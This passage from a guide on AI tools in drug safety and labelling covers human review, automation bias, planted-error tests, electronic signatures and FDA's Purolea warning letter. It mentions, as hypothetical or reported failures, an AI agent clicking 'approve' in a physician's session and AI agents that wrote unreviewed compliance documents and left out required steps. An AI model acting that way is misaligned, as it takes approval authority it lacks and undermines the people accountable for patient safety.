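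LLMs can also help a physician find the cases. Safety scientists often depend on technical staff to write database queries, and CIOMS reports a test in which GPT-4 wrote them from plain-language questions. The model passed 8.3% of the tests when given only the structure of the database, and 78.3% with a document that explained how the company uses its data. About one query in five still failed, and a faulty query can run and return seven liver cases instead of nine without any sign of an error. Before relying on a count, the physician can check that the result includes the cases she already knows about, such as the one from Ohio.

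### Which steps could move on the loop

CIOMS suggests that basic tasks, such as removing personal data and coding drugs and events, may need little human intervention. Systems that assess whether a drug caused an event often need a person in the loop on every case, because the reports are incomplete and the answer depends on clinical context. CIOMS doesn't list which steps should move to a person on the loop, who monitors the process instead. If a company wants no person in or on the loop for a safety process, CIOMS expects the company to justify this with a risk assessment.

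CIOMS's own examples show how far this has gone in practice:

| Task | Who checks the output | Status in the CIOMS report |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from reports | A person checks every case | Trial |
| Translating reports | A person checks every translation | In use since 2021 |
| Removing duplicates | No check on most results; reviewers can correct groups they study | Entering routine use |
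| Judging the cause | A physician decides | Study |
| Dismissing false signals | Medical experts check the results | Study |

Only duplicate removal runs mostly without a check on each result, because there are so many reports. The case for fewer checks is stronger for the translation tool. Its team first tested it on Portuguese, where it cut translation work by about 30%, and then added five languages. People now correct fewer than 10% of its translations, and the team is considering checking only samples, with a separate sample size for each language.

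That correction rate alone is weak evidence, because it counts trivial and serious edits alike, and the team's quality score measures only word overlap with reference translations. Before moving to samples, the team could count only the corrections that changed the drug, the event, the seriousness or the outcome, and calculate an upper bound on their rate.

It is also unsettled how long a tool must perform well before companies can reduce manual checks. Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, writes that companies could interpret the CIOMS report as accepting 12 months of solid results as grounds for doing so. Staff might then review only the data that the tool marks as low-confidence. Bryant works for ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software, and he acknowledges that nobody has formalised this approach and that regulators would have to accept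 it. A fixed period is a poor measure because the number of cases can vary so much. Results on 400 serious liver cases over three months are much stronger evidence of how well a tool performs than results on 40 over twelve months.

Companies should probably automate coding more slowly than CIOMS suggests, at least for serious events, because one wrong term can change the reporting deadline. A company could let software code non-serious events under supervision and keep a human coder on every case that mentions a hospital, a death or an organ failure. Norén finds it hard to say what "on the loop" would mean in drug safety. A person can take over a self-driving car while it is moving, but someone who reviews a sample of last month's cases finds an error after the 15-day deadline has passed.

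### What EMA and the UK regulator plan

EMA's planned questions and answers on AI in drug safety are meant to address such points. EMA launched a survey in May 2026, and the next step is a public consultation in spring 2027. It chose the question format so that it can add answers as new cases come up. The guidance will cover human and veterinary medicines.

Industry associations support the format. They have asked for answers on validation, performance monitoring, human oversight, transparency and what inspectors will expect. They also asked what legal status the answers would have under the EU's Biotech Act, and EMA replied that the document will contribute to the guidance under that act.

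The rules underlying the AI guidance are also changing. According to EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* (2026), the agency's safety committee is revising the EU's good practice modules on adverse reaction reports and signal management while it advises on the guidance. These revisions are another reason to expect that an AI procedure written now will have to change.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) prefers a global framework for AI in drug safety over UK-specific guidance, according to Pink Sheet's *MHRA Backs Global AI Framework For Pharmacovigilance Over UK-Specific Guidance*. A company that sells in the UK therefore has little reason to wait for separate UK guidance before writing its own procedure.

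### Device complaints and incident reports

These plans concern medicines. Device makers handle complaints under different rules, so a tool built for drug reports can fail on device complaints, for example by misjudging which ones are reportable.

Suppose an infusion pump stops and its alarm stays silent, but a nurse notices and replaces the pump before the patient is harmed. An AI tool that looks only for injuries would file this as a routine complaint. Under the US device rule, however, the manufacturer must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 calendar days from the day any employee, including someone on the repair desk, becomes aware of the event. A tool that sorts device complaints therefore has to look for dangerous malfunctions as well as harm, and a person with technical knowledge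 has to judge what harm the malfunction could cause if it happened again.

A text comparison can also mistake separate failures for duplicates. Malfunction complaints often don't describe a patient, so the software has no age or medical history to compare. Ten hospitals that report "pump stopped, no alarm" in nearly the same words may have ten faulty pumps, which would be strong evidence of a defect. The tool should compare serial numbers and event dates, and treat similar wording as a reason to group complaints rather than to merge them.

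Device reports are also coded differently. Regulators use a set of terms from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum that covers the device problem, its cause and the effect on the patient. An LLM can suggest the problem code from the complaint, but the cause is often unknown until an engineer has examined the device. A tool that fills in every field will tend to offer a cause anyway, and a guess such as "battery failure" may discourage the engineer from looking further. The cause field should stay empty until the investigation ends.

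An injury caused by user error can still be reportable, because the US rule counts user error and poor labelling among the ways a device can contribute to harm. If several nurses forget to close the same clamp, the instructions may be confusing. The safety team should send those complaints to the people who write the instructions for use.

The EU rules create a risk like the one with PVLens. Manufacturers don't have to report a serious incident individually if it is an expected side effect that is clearly documented in the product information, quantified in the technical file, and tracked through trend reports. If a tool wrongly lists "skin burn" as documented for a heating device, a burn that the company should report within days could appear only in a trend report. As with the tablet, a person should read the passage in the instructions before the company decides not to report.

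## Designing review that catches the tool's errors

In almost every task companies give these tools, the last safeguard is a person who reads the output and accepts or corrects it. How much protection the reviewer provides depends on their detection rate, the share of errors they find.

### How many errors get through

The basic sum is simple:

errors passed = errors made × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a tool drafts a safety briefing of 200 statements, and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors misses 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 of them on average. If her chance of finding each error doesn't depend on the others, she finds all four in 24% of such briefings (0.7⁴). The other 76% reach the safety committee with at least one error. For a 95% chance of finding all four, she would have to find almost 99% of errors.

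Omissions need to be calculated separately. If the same briefing leaves out three important facts and the reviewer notices only 20% of omissions, they will miss an average of 2.4, twice the number of false statements they miss.

The formula also leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces. If she wrongly changes 1% of the briefing's 196 correct statements, she adds about two errors, more than the 1.2 she lets through. She should therefore have to cite a source passage for each correction, just as the tool does for each claim.

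A better tool helps less than the formula suggests, because people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. CIOMS calls this the low prevalence effect, and says that high-performing systems may need their own monitoring strategies because of it. Suppose engineers halve the error rate, so that the briefing contains two errors. A reviewer who still finds 70% of errors misses 0.6 on average. If her detection rate falls to 50% because errors are rarer, she misses 1.0, and the company gets a third of the improvement it expected.

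### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads people to follow a tool's wrong advice and to overlook problems it didn't flag, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software. A safety physician makes the first mistake when she accepts a tool's false statement that the US label lists hepatic necrosis. A labelling specialist makes the second when she misses a problem in one country's label because the tool passed it and she never opened it.

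Carelessness explains only part of reviewers' over-reliance on a tool. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they concluded that over-reliance comes from how people divide their attention. A reviewer with six other tasks focuses on the places where she expects problems, and she doesn't expect them from a tool that has been right for the last 300 statements.

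Time pressure can make reviewers' errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Under time pressure the rate stayed the same, but their estimates were further from the truth. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts when they received it, because the 560 assessments include some where the AI was right.

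Checking a statement against its source takes up to a minute, so checking 200 statements can take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer with one hour has 18 seconds for each. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output that is harder to verify independently, which is a reason to worry about summaries drawn from thousands of documents.

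Fluent text may add to the effect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people that tested an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. The tool explained its reasoning in plain language. Among lay people, the LLM's explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady with wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

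Drug company staff can be experts in one part of a document and lay readers of another. A labelling specialist will probably notice a misquoted contraindication, but she may have no reason to doubt a well-written paragraph on how the drug damages liver cells.

### When professionals receive wrong advice

The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers made up the "AI" suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

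| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers believed they were using a newly developed product, so the experiment measures how they respond to advice presented as coming from AI. The error rate, 12 of 40 cases, is also far higher than a company would accept in a tool.

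NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a later trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

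According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered how to evaluate an LLM's output. Every participant took it, so the trial can't show how much training helps. But doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, which matters for a company that plans to rely on an annual e-learning module.

Warnings did help in a follow-up trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians trained in AI were given six cases, three of which came with a seriously wrong recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

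The true benefit could therefore be trivial or large, or anything in between, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light's color was based on the average of three other LLMs' ratings. If those models share a mistake with the first one, the light turns green on a wrong answer, and the reviewer has one more reason to accept it.

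### When the source seems to support the error

Linking every answer to its source is supposed to help reviewers catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answers and cited sources, rated whether each source supported the answer it was cited for, and could change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

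According to the published counts, the LLM was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these 92 (52%) before they saw its answer, and in 31 (34%) afterward. They changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none of the 44 they had already gotten wrong.

Participants were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they judged that no source supported the LLM's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the LLM's answer.

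The numbers are small, and the physicians did the rating themselves. Some wrong answers were probably more plausible than others, which would have led physicians both to see support in the sources and to change their minds. Checking a label is also easier than this task, because a reviewer can usually tell whether a sentence lists hepatic necrosis by reading it, while deciding whether a case report supports a diagnosis takes judgement. But a physician can still wrongly see support for the tool's answer if she reads "hepatic necrosis has been reported with other medicines of this class" just after seeing the tool mark the event as listed.

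### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, however, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, especially in tasks that involved decisions.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with an LLM than with conventional resources, whether the LLM gave the first opinion or the second. The trial didn't show that doctors using the LLM did better than the LLM alone. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar conclusion.

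The dermatology counts fit this pattern too. The LLM was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians were right in 82.6% with its help. In 171 cases the physicians were wrong at first and the LLM was right, and in 61 of these they didn't adopt its answer. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts are especially likely to distrust advice from software, even after they are told it is more accurate than they are.

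The results undermine the assumption that adding a person always makes the output better, but they don't mean a drug company should remove its reviewers. The experiments mostly compare average scores on questions with a known answer, and no comparable result exists for labels or safety reports. An average also gives a late report of a fatal reaction the same weight as a trivial slip. Where tests show that the software does something more reliably than people, such as finding every changed word between two versions, the reviewer's time is better spent on what the change means.

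### Evidence from drug safety

Almost all of this evidence comes from doctors making diagnoses. CIOMS reports "limited experience" with studies of human-AI teams in drug safety. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which safety or labelling staff received deliberately wrong AI output. The company that tried using GPT-4 to fill in case fields counted only the corrections its staff made.

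Pharmacy is the closest profession with a recent experiment. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed US pharmacists compared images of dispensed pills with the prescribed product. An AI system gave its opinion either from the start or after the pharmacist had decided, and only if it disagreed. The researchers chose images that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to about 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

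The published outcome is the pharmacists' trust in the AI, which they rated from 0 to 100 after every image. Trust fell about two points further when the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision than when the same kind of error was on screen from the start. The difference is small for one image but could add up over a day of false alarms.

Drug-safety staff may do better than the doctors in these trials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and several of the studies with strong effects used paid online workers with no stake in the result.

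However, errors were common in these experiments but are rare with a good label tool. Staff also do this review every day, with no researcher watching. A company therefore has to measure its own detection rate rather than take one from the published trials.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, or an average of 0.36 of the four errors in the briefing. But their misses are unlikely to be independent when both read the same AI draft.

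Some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose two of four errors are obvious and every reviewer finds them, while the other two are plausible and each reviewer finds each one 40% of the time. Each reviewer then finds 70% of the errors on average. But after two independent reviews, 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 errors remain on average, double the 0.36 that would remain if every error had a 70% chance of being found.

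The shared draft's order of facts, confident wording and omitted contraindication also steer both reviewers in the same way. A second reviewer who can see her colleague's initials on every page may read faster, and the first may have read faster too because she knew someone would follow.

The second reader is more independent if she starts from the source. She reads the nine liver reports, writes down what the committee needs to know, and only then opens the draft, without her colleague's comments. Using a different AI tool for the second check is cheaper, but the two tools may have been trained on much of the same text and make some of the same mistakes.

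### Six ways to design the review

A company can combine several designs. They differ in cost and in the errors they catch:

| Design | Extra cost | Catches best | Still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the case before seeing the output | Close to doing the task by hand | Wrong decisions and omissions | Errors where the reviewer changes her mind and accepts the tool's answer |
| Open the source before accepting | Up to a minute per statement | False statements, lost qualifiers | Omissions |
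| Read a random share of unflagged text | In proportion to the share | Repeated patterns of missed items | Most single misses |
| Plant known errors | Preparation and some review time | No real errors directly; it measures detection | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Second reader for high-risk items | A second reading of those items | Errors that one person overlooked | Errors in the other items |
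| Limit the workload | More staff or fewer outputs | Errors that a hurried reader misses | Errors that look right however long she looks |

Having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the tool's output has the best research behind it, though the results conflict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. The Columbia account supports this, since even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own judgement, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first. Those who judged first rarely revised their view, even when the AI could have helped.

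In the dermatology study, all 46 physicians recorded their own answer first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the LLM contradicted. The company can therefore require reviewers who change their first answer to write down the passage that changed their mind.

This design suits short decisions with serious consequences. A safety physician can decide whether hepatic necrosis is expected by reading two or three sections of a label, and the tool's answer can stay hidden until she has recorded hers. The design makes little sense for a 60-label comparison, because she would have to do the whole comparison herself before seeing the tool's. For a summary, the list of required facts she writes before seeing the draft serves the same purpose with less work.

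Opening the source is the basic check for false statements. The software can keep the "accept" button inactive until the reviewer has opened the passage, but she may open it without reading it. A better control is to have her mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, with no answer selected in advance.

The tool's own explanation is a poor substitute for the source. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. They recovered from wrong AI answers 27.5% of the time when they saw only the answer and 47.5% when an LLM also explained it, so more than half the wrong answers still got past them. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy was 61.7% with the biased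 AI alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* on the trade site AuntMinnieEurope.

*Trusting the Tool* offers a reason for the mixed results, arguing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An exact quotation from a label makes checking that easy, but three paragraphs of reasoning about what caused an injury usually don't.

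Reading unflagged text is the only one of these designs that specifically targets what a tool missed, such as the "abscess" that a reviewer found after LabelComp failed to highlight it. Software should pick a random share of the text, because a reviewer who chooses the pages will tend to pick familiar ones. To check a summary, the reviewer reads the chosen sections of the source and notes anything the draft should have included. If the draft omits three facts and she reads a tenth of the source, she has a 27% chance of finding at least one. Over 20 such summaries, she would find about six of the 60 omissions, enough to notice a pattern such as missing footnotes.

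Having a second reader check a whole document takes a lot of time, but having one check only the riskiest statements is practical. Suppose 40 of the briefing's 200 statements concern doses, contraindications or deadlines, and errors are equally common throughout. One reviewer misses an average of 0.24 errors in those 40 statements. An independent second reader cuts that to about 0.07 and adds 40 minutes. Missed errors across the whole briefing fall only from 1.20 to 1.03, but those most likely to hurt someone fall by 70%.

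Workload limits cost the most if they require hiring, so managers will be tempted to drop them first. The limits should cover statements reviewed per hour and hours of review per day, and the software can enforce them by closing the queue. A case that reaches the safety physician on day 14 of a 15-day deadline will get a rushed review whatever the procedure requires, so the company needs an internal deadline several days earlier.

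Reviewers also need regular work without the tool. Medical Economics lists deskilling as one reason physicians add less to AI than people expect. A safety scientist who hasn't written a case narrative from raw notes in two years may no longer know what a good one contains. Doing a few cases a month entirely by hand maintains the skill and gives the company a baseline.

### Planting errors to measure detection

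The company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many they catch. CIOMS suggests a similar exercise to counter automation bias, using simulated false outputs in a training environment.

1. Collect realistic errors, ideally from the tool's own past mistakes: a lost renal limit, 2% instead of 0.2%, a reaction that belongs to the gel.
2. Insert them into copies of real drafts, and delete some required facts to create omissions. Keep a list of every change.
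3. Mix these copies into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, but not where.
4. Count the planted errors they find, with false statements and omissions separate, and count the correct statements they mark as wrong.
5. Withdraw every copy and check it off the list.

The count of correct statements marked as wrong is there because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate.

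If reviewers find 28 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The company can use this rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 14 real errors in the same period, the true number was probably about 14/0.70 = 20, so they missed about six. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors are easier, the company will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the number of missed errors.

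Planting errors in live work can introduce the very mistakes the company is trying to prevent, for example if a reviewer misses a deleted contraindication and nobody withdraws the copy. It is safer to plant errors in drafts of documents that the company has already finished, using a system that can't send anything to a regulator. Reviewers may recognise an old document, so the team should give them ones they didn't work on.

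The company can use the results to set the other controls. If reviewers find 75% of planted errors in their first hour and 50% in their third, the company has evidence for a two-hour limit. If they find 80% of the false statements but 15% of the omissions, more time per page won't help much, and the company needs lists of required facts or a second reader who starts from the source. Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, though nobody seems to have tested this with safety staff.

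Managers should use the results to change the process, not to rank people. Staff who fear a low score will mark every doubtful sentence as an error, which slows the work and makes the measurements useless.

### The objection that human review gives false assurance

Critics of mandatory human oversight argue that it can make a system look safer than it is. An auditor will accept a procedure that names a reviewer whether the reviewer finds 90% of errors or 30%. The company may then test the tool less, as the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 allows when a person makes the final decision. If that person catches few errors, both the testing and the review are weak, but each seems to make up for the other.

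The reviewer also gets blamed when an error reaches a label. Investigators find her name beside the error and conclude that she didn't follow the procedure, so nobody has to ask why the tool made the error or who gave her 200 statements to check in an hour.

Marketing can reinforce the false assurance. *Augmented Safety* (Wellins and Hegde, 2026), a blog post from IQVIA, which sells drug-safety services, calls human-in-the-loop an operating requirement that "ensures" final decisions reflect accountable expertise, but gives no figure for how often reviewers catch errors. By contrast, the researchers who tested biased AI on the 457 clinicians wrote that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

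Human review can catch an AI tool's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used an experimental medical LLM to assess patients suspected of having heart muscle disease. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the LLM's responses. They usually caught these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall than those they made without the LLM. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it may leave out hallucinations they didn't notice.

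Others argue that experiments exaggerate how readily professionals copy a tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes written with and without a chatbot's help in a real-world trial, and software couldn't reliably tell them apart. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a wrong statement, because the trial didn't plant any.

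A third reply is that unaided people make mistakes too. The dermatology physicians were wrong 29% of the time before they saw the LLM's answer. The fair comparison for a safety team is with its old manual process, whose error rate may also be unmeasured.

These replies justify keeping the reviewer, because she cuts the number of errors that reach the committee from four to 1.2. They don't address the complaint about unmeasured review. A company can do that by basing the credit it gives human review in its risk rating on a measured detection rate, and by assuming a low rate until it has one.

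To address the blame problem, the company needs to change how it treats reviewers. *From model failure to system harm* cites work showing that a clinician can provide meaningful oversight only if she has the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene, and a real opportunity to do so. A label reviewer therefore needs to be fluent in the label's language, have a manageable workload, be able to reject a draft without a manager's permission, and see the text before it goes to the regulator. If she misses an error on a day when her queue was over the limit, investigators should record the workload as a cause, and the manager who set it should have to explain it.

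## Approval, accountability and records

After a reviewer corrects an AI output, someone must approve it on the company's behalf. The company must also keep a record that shows an inspector, perhaps years later, who approved it and on what evidence.

### Who approves what

The law fixes only a few of these roles. In the EU, every company that holds a drug approval must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who oversees its safety system. Device makers must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. In the US, an authorised official of the applicant, or its attorney or agent, signs the form that goes to FDA with a label supplement. Companies assign the other approvals in their own procedures. For the joint-pain tablet, they might look like this:

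| Decision | Who approves | What the approver should examine |
|---|---|---|
| The Ohio case is serious and unexpected | Safety physician | The original report and the US label in force on 2 March |
| The nine cases justify a new warning | Safety committee, with its chair signing | The cases, other explanations and the number of patients treated |
| The wording in the core data sheet | Safety, medical, legal and regulatory leads | The draft, its sources and the committee's decision |
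| The US supplement | Regulatory lead and authorised official | Whether the submitted label matches the approved wording |
| The printer's proof | Quality unit | Whether the proof matches the current label text |

A tool can prepare material for these decisions, but a person has to make them. A regulator's approval doesn't relieve the company of responsibility either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug injury case, the US Supreme Court called it a central premise of federal drug regulation that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times.

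### What a signature asserts

The US rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, set the conditions under which FDA accepts an electronic signature in place of a handwritten one. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The software must link the signature to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another record. The company must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign.

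Stating what each signature means is especially useful when a tool wrote the draft. If four people sign the liver warning as "approved", each may assume that someone else compared it with the nine reports. The meanings in the rule are only examples, so the company can define narrower ones. The safety physician might sign for "checked every claim against its source" and the head of labelling for "approved for submission". If an error gets through, an investigator can then see whether anyone signed for the check that failed. The physician's signature means that she did the check she signed for and accepts responsibility for having done it, not that the text is free of errors.

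An AI tool can't sign, because each signature must belong to one individual whose identity the company has verified, and only that person may use it. An AI agent, a program that carries out several steps by itself, would break this rule if it clicked "approve" in a physician's logged-in session, even if she would have agreed with the approval.

There is a practical reason too. An inspector can ask the physician why she chose a particular interval for liver tests, but can't rely on an LLM's explanation of its own output.

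The AI vendor can't take over the company's responsibility because it doesn't hold the product's approval, though it may owe the company compensation under their contract. According to an article in National Law Review, FDA could try to regulate AI products sold for manufacturing compliance, as it has done in rare cases with other products, such as reagents that test drugs for bacterial toxins, but it is unlikely to do so.

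### The Purolea letter

In October 2025 FDA spent three days inspecting Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company had also released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable.

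According to a separate part of the letter, the company told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. FDA wrote that the company had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance, and that its failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c). That rule requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

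Investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to FDA's letter to the owner, she replied that she wasn't aware of the requirement because the AI agent had never told her about it. This is an extreme case of the problem of omissions, because someone who has never heard of process validation won't ask a tool about it or notice that it is missing from the answer.

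The company had already stopped production. FDA wrote that if the company resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The agency also reminded the owner that she is responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of her agreements with contractors, which FDA regards as extensions of the manufacturer.

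Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), doesn't think FDA objects to drafting documents with AI. In her reading, the agency's complaint was that nobody reviewed the drafts and nobody at the company knew enough to see what was wrong with them. She notes that FDA criticised only the outputs, but she advises using a closed system so that the company also knows what goes into the tool and which sources it draws on.

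### Does the letter apply to labelling and safety teams?

The rule in the Purolea letter covers manufacturing, so it applies to a labelling team mainly through printed labels. FDA's manufacturing rules make the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting labelling materials, and the master production record must contain a copy of each label, signed and dated by whoever approved it. The letter is directly relevant if an AI tool compared the printer's proof with the approved text, but it doesn't directly apply to decisions to add a liver warning or classify a case as expected.

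Lawyers also say the letter did not create a new AI rule. In BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, James Boiani of the law firm Epstein Becker Green calls it a traditional case about missing oversight by a quality unit. *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), by the consultancy Global Key Solutions, reviewed five FDA documents that mention AI and found that the AI remark always accompanied more serious and better-established violations.

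Labelling and safety teams have similar responsibilities under other rules. FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) is a letter to a company that sold an AI app for screening older people. It cites one provision under which a product is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular", and another under which a device is misbranded if the company fails to provide required information, including adverse event reports. Neither provision has an exception for mistakes made by software.

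Omitting a risk can be enough for FDA to object to a drug's promotional material. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes FDA's complaint about a patient brochure for Alymsys, a cancer drug from Amneal. The brochure named broad types of cancer on its first pages but didn't give the limitations on use until page four. FDA also objected to missing risk information. An AI summary could easily have the same faults, and FDA's objection wouldn't depend on who wrote the text.

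Purolea broke the rule by failing to review its documents, whether or not they contained errors, while a labelling team that skips its review usually breaks the law only if the text is wrong. Safety teams are in between, because US rules require written procedures for evaluating and reporting adverse events, and an inspector can object if a team skips a review that its procedure calls for.

In *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper advises companies to apply the lesson to their other regulated work. This is sensible even where the rule doesn't apply, because a company that can't show who reviewed an AI-drafted warning will have trouble defending the warning.

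### Earlier letters that mentioned AI

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* reported that Purolea's letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI. At least two earlier letters do mention it. FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), dated 10 February 2025, concerns software sold to diagnose muscle, joint and nerve disorders, and the SeniorLife letter is dated 21 August 2025.

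In both of those letters, AI was part of the product, and FDA's main complaint was that the company lacked clearance or approval to sell it. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the earlier letters the same way and calls Purolea's the first about a company using AI as a compliance tool. Whether or not it was the first, Purolea's letter is therefore the relevant precedent for a company that drafts documents with AI.

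### What the record must keep

When a physician pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a draft, the document system records that she added it and when, so the text looks like hers. The record of the chatbot's use therefore has to begin before the text enters the document system.

The company should keep these items for any output that changes a label, goes to a regulator or affects a deadline. The table compares them with Part 11 and with Annex 11, the part of the EU's manufacturing guide that covers computer systems.

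| Item | What it shows | US Part 11 | EU Annex 11 (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and their versions | What the tool and the reviewer could read | Not listed | Not listed |
| Prompt, with any built-in instructions | What the tool had to do | Log of operator entries | Not listed |
| Model version and settings | Which test results apply | Validated system | Validated system, controlled changes |
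| Raw output | What the tool wrote before anyone edited it | Changes must not hide earlier entries | Log of changes and deletions, depending on risk |
| Reviewer's changes | What a person corrected | Time-stamped log | Log of changes and deletions, depending on risk |
| Reasons for the changes | Why she corrected it | Not required | Required for changes to relevant data |
| Decision, name and time | Who is accountable | Name, date, time and meaning | Date and time, with a permanent link to the record |

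Neither text mentions prompts or language models. Part 11 dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, so it applies to the file on the Ohio case but probably not to a background search on competitors' drugs. The audit trail must record when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and the company must keep it at least as long as the record. US rules require companies to keep adverse event records for ten years.

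Annex 11 applies to manufacturing data, according to TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11* (2026), a software vendor's summary. It focuses on whether data are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A safety team can test its own AI records against the same criteria. For example, if a physician makes a change in July and writes down the reason the following March, the reason isn't contemporaneous.

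A draft revision would expand Annex 11 from five pages to 19, according to Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025). Clinical Pathways expected a final version in mid-2026. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* reports that the draft strengthens requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and supplier oversight. In May 2026, TechnoLynx still described the 2011 text as current.

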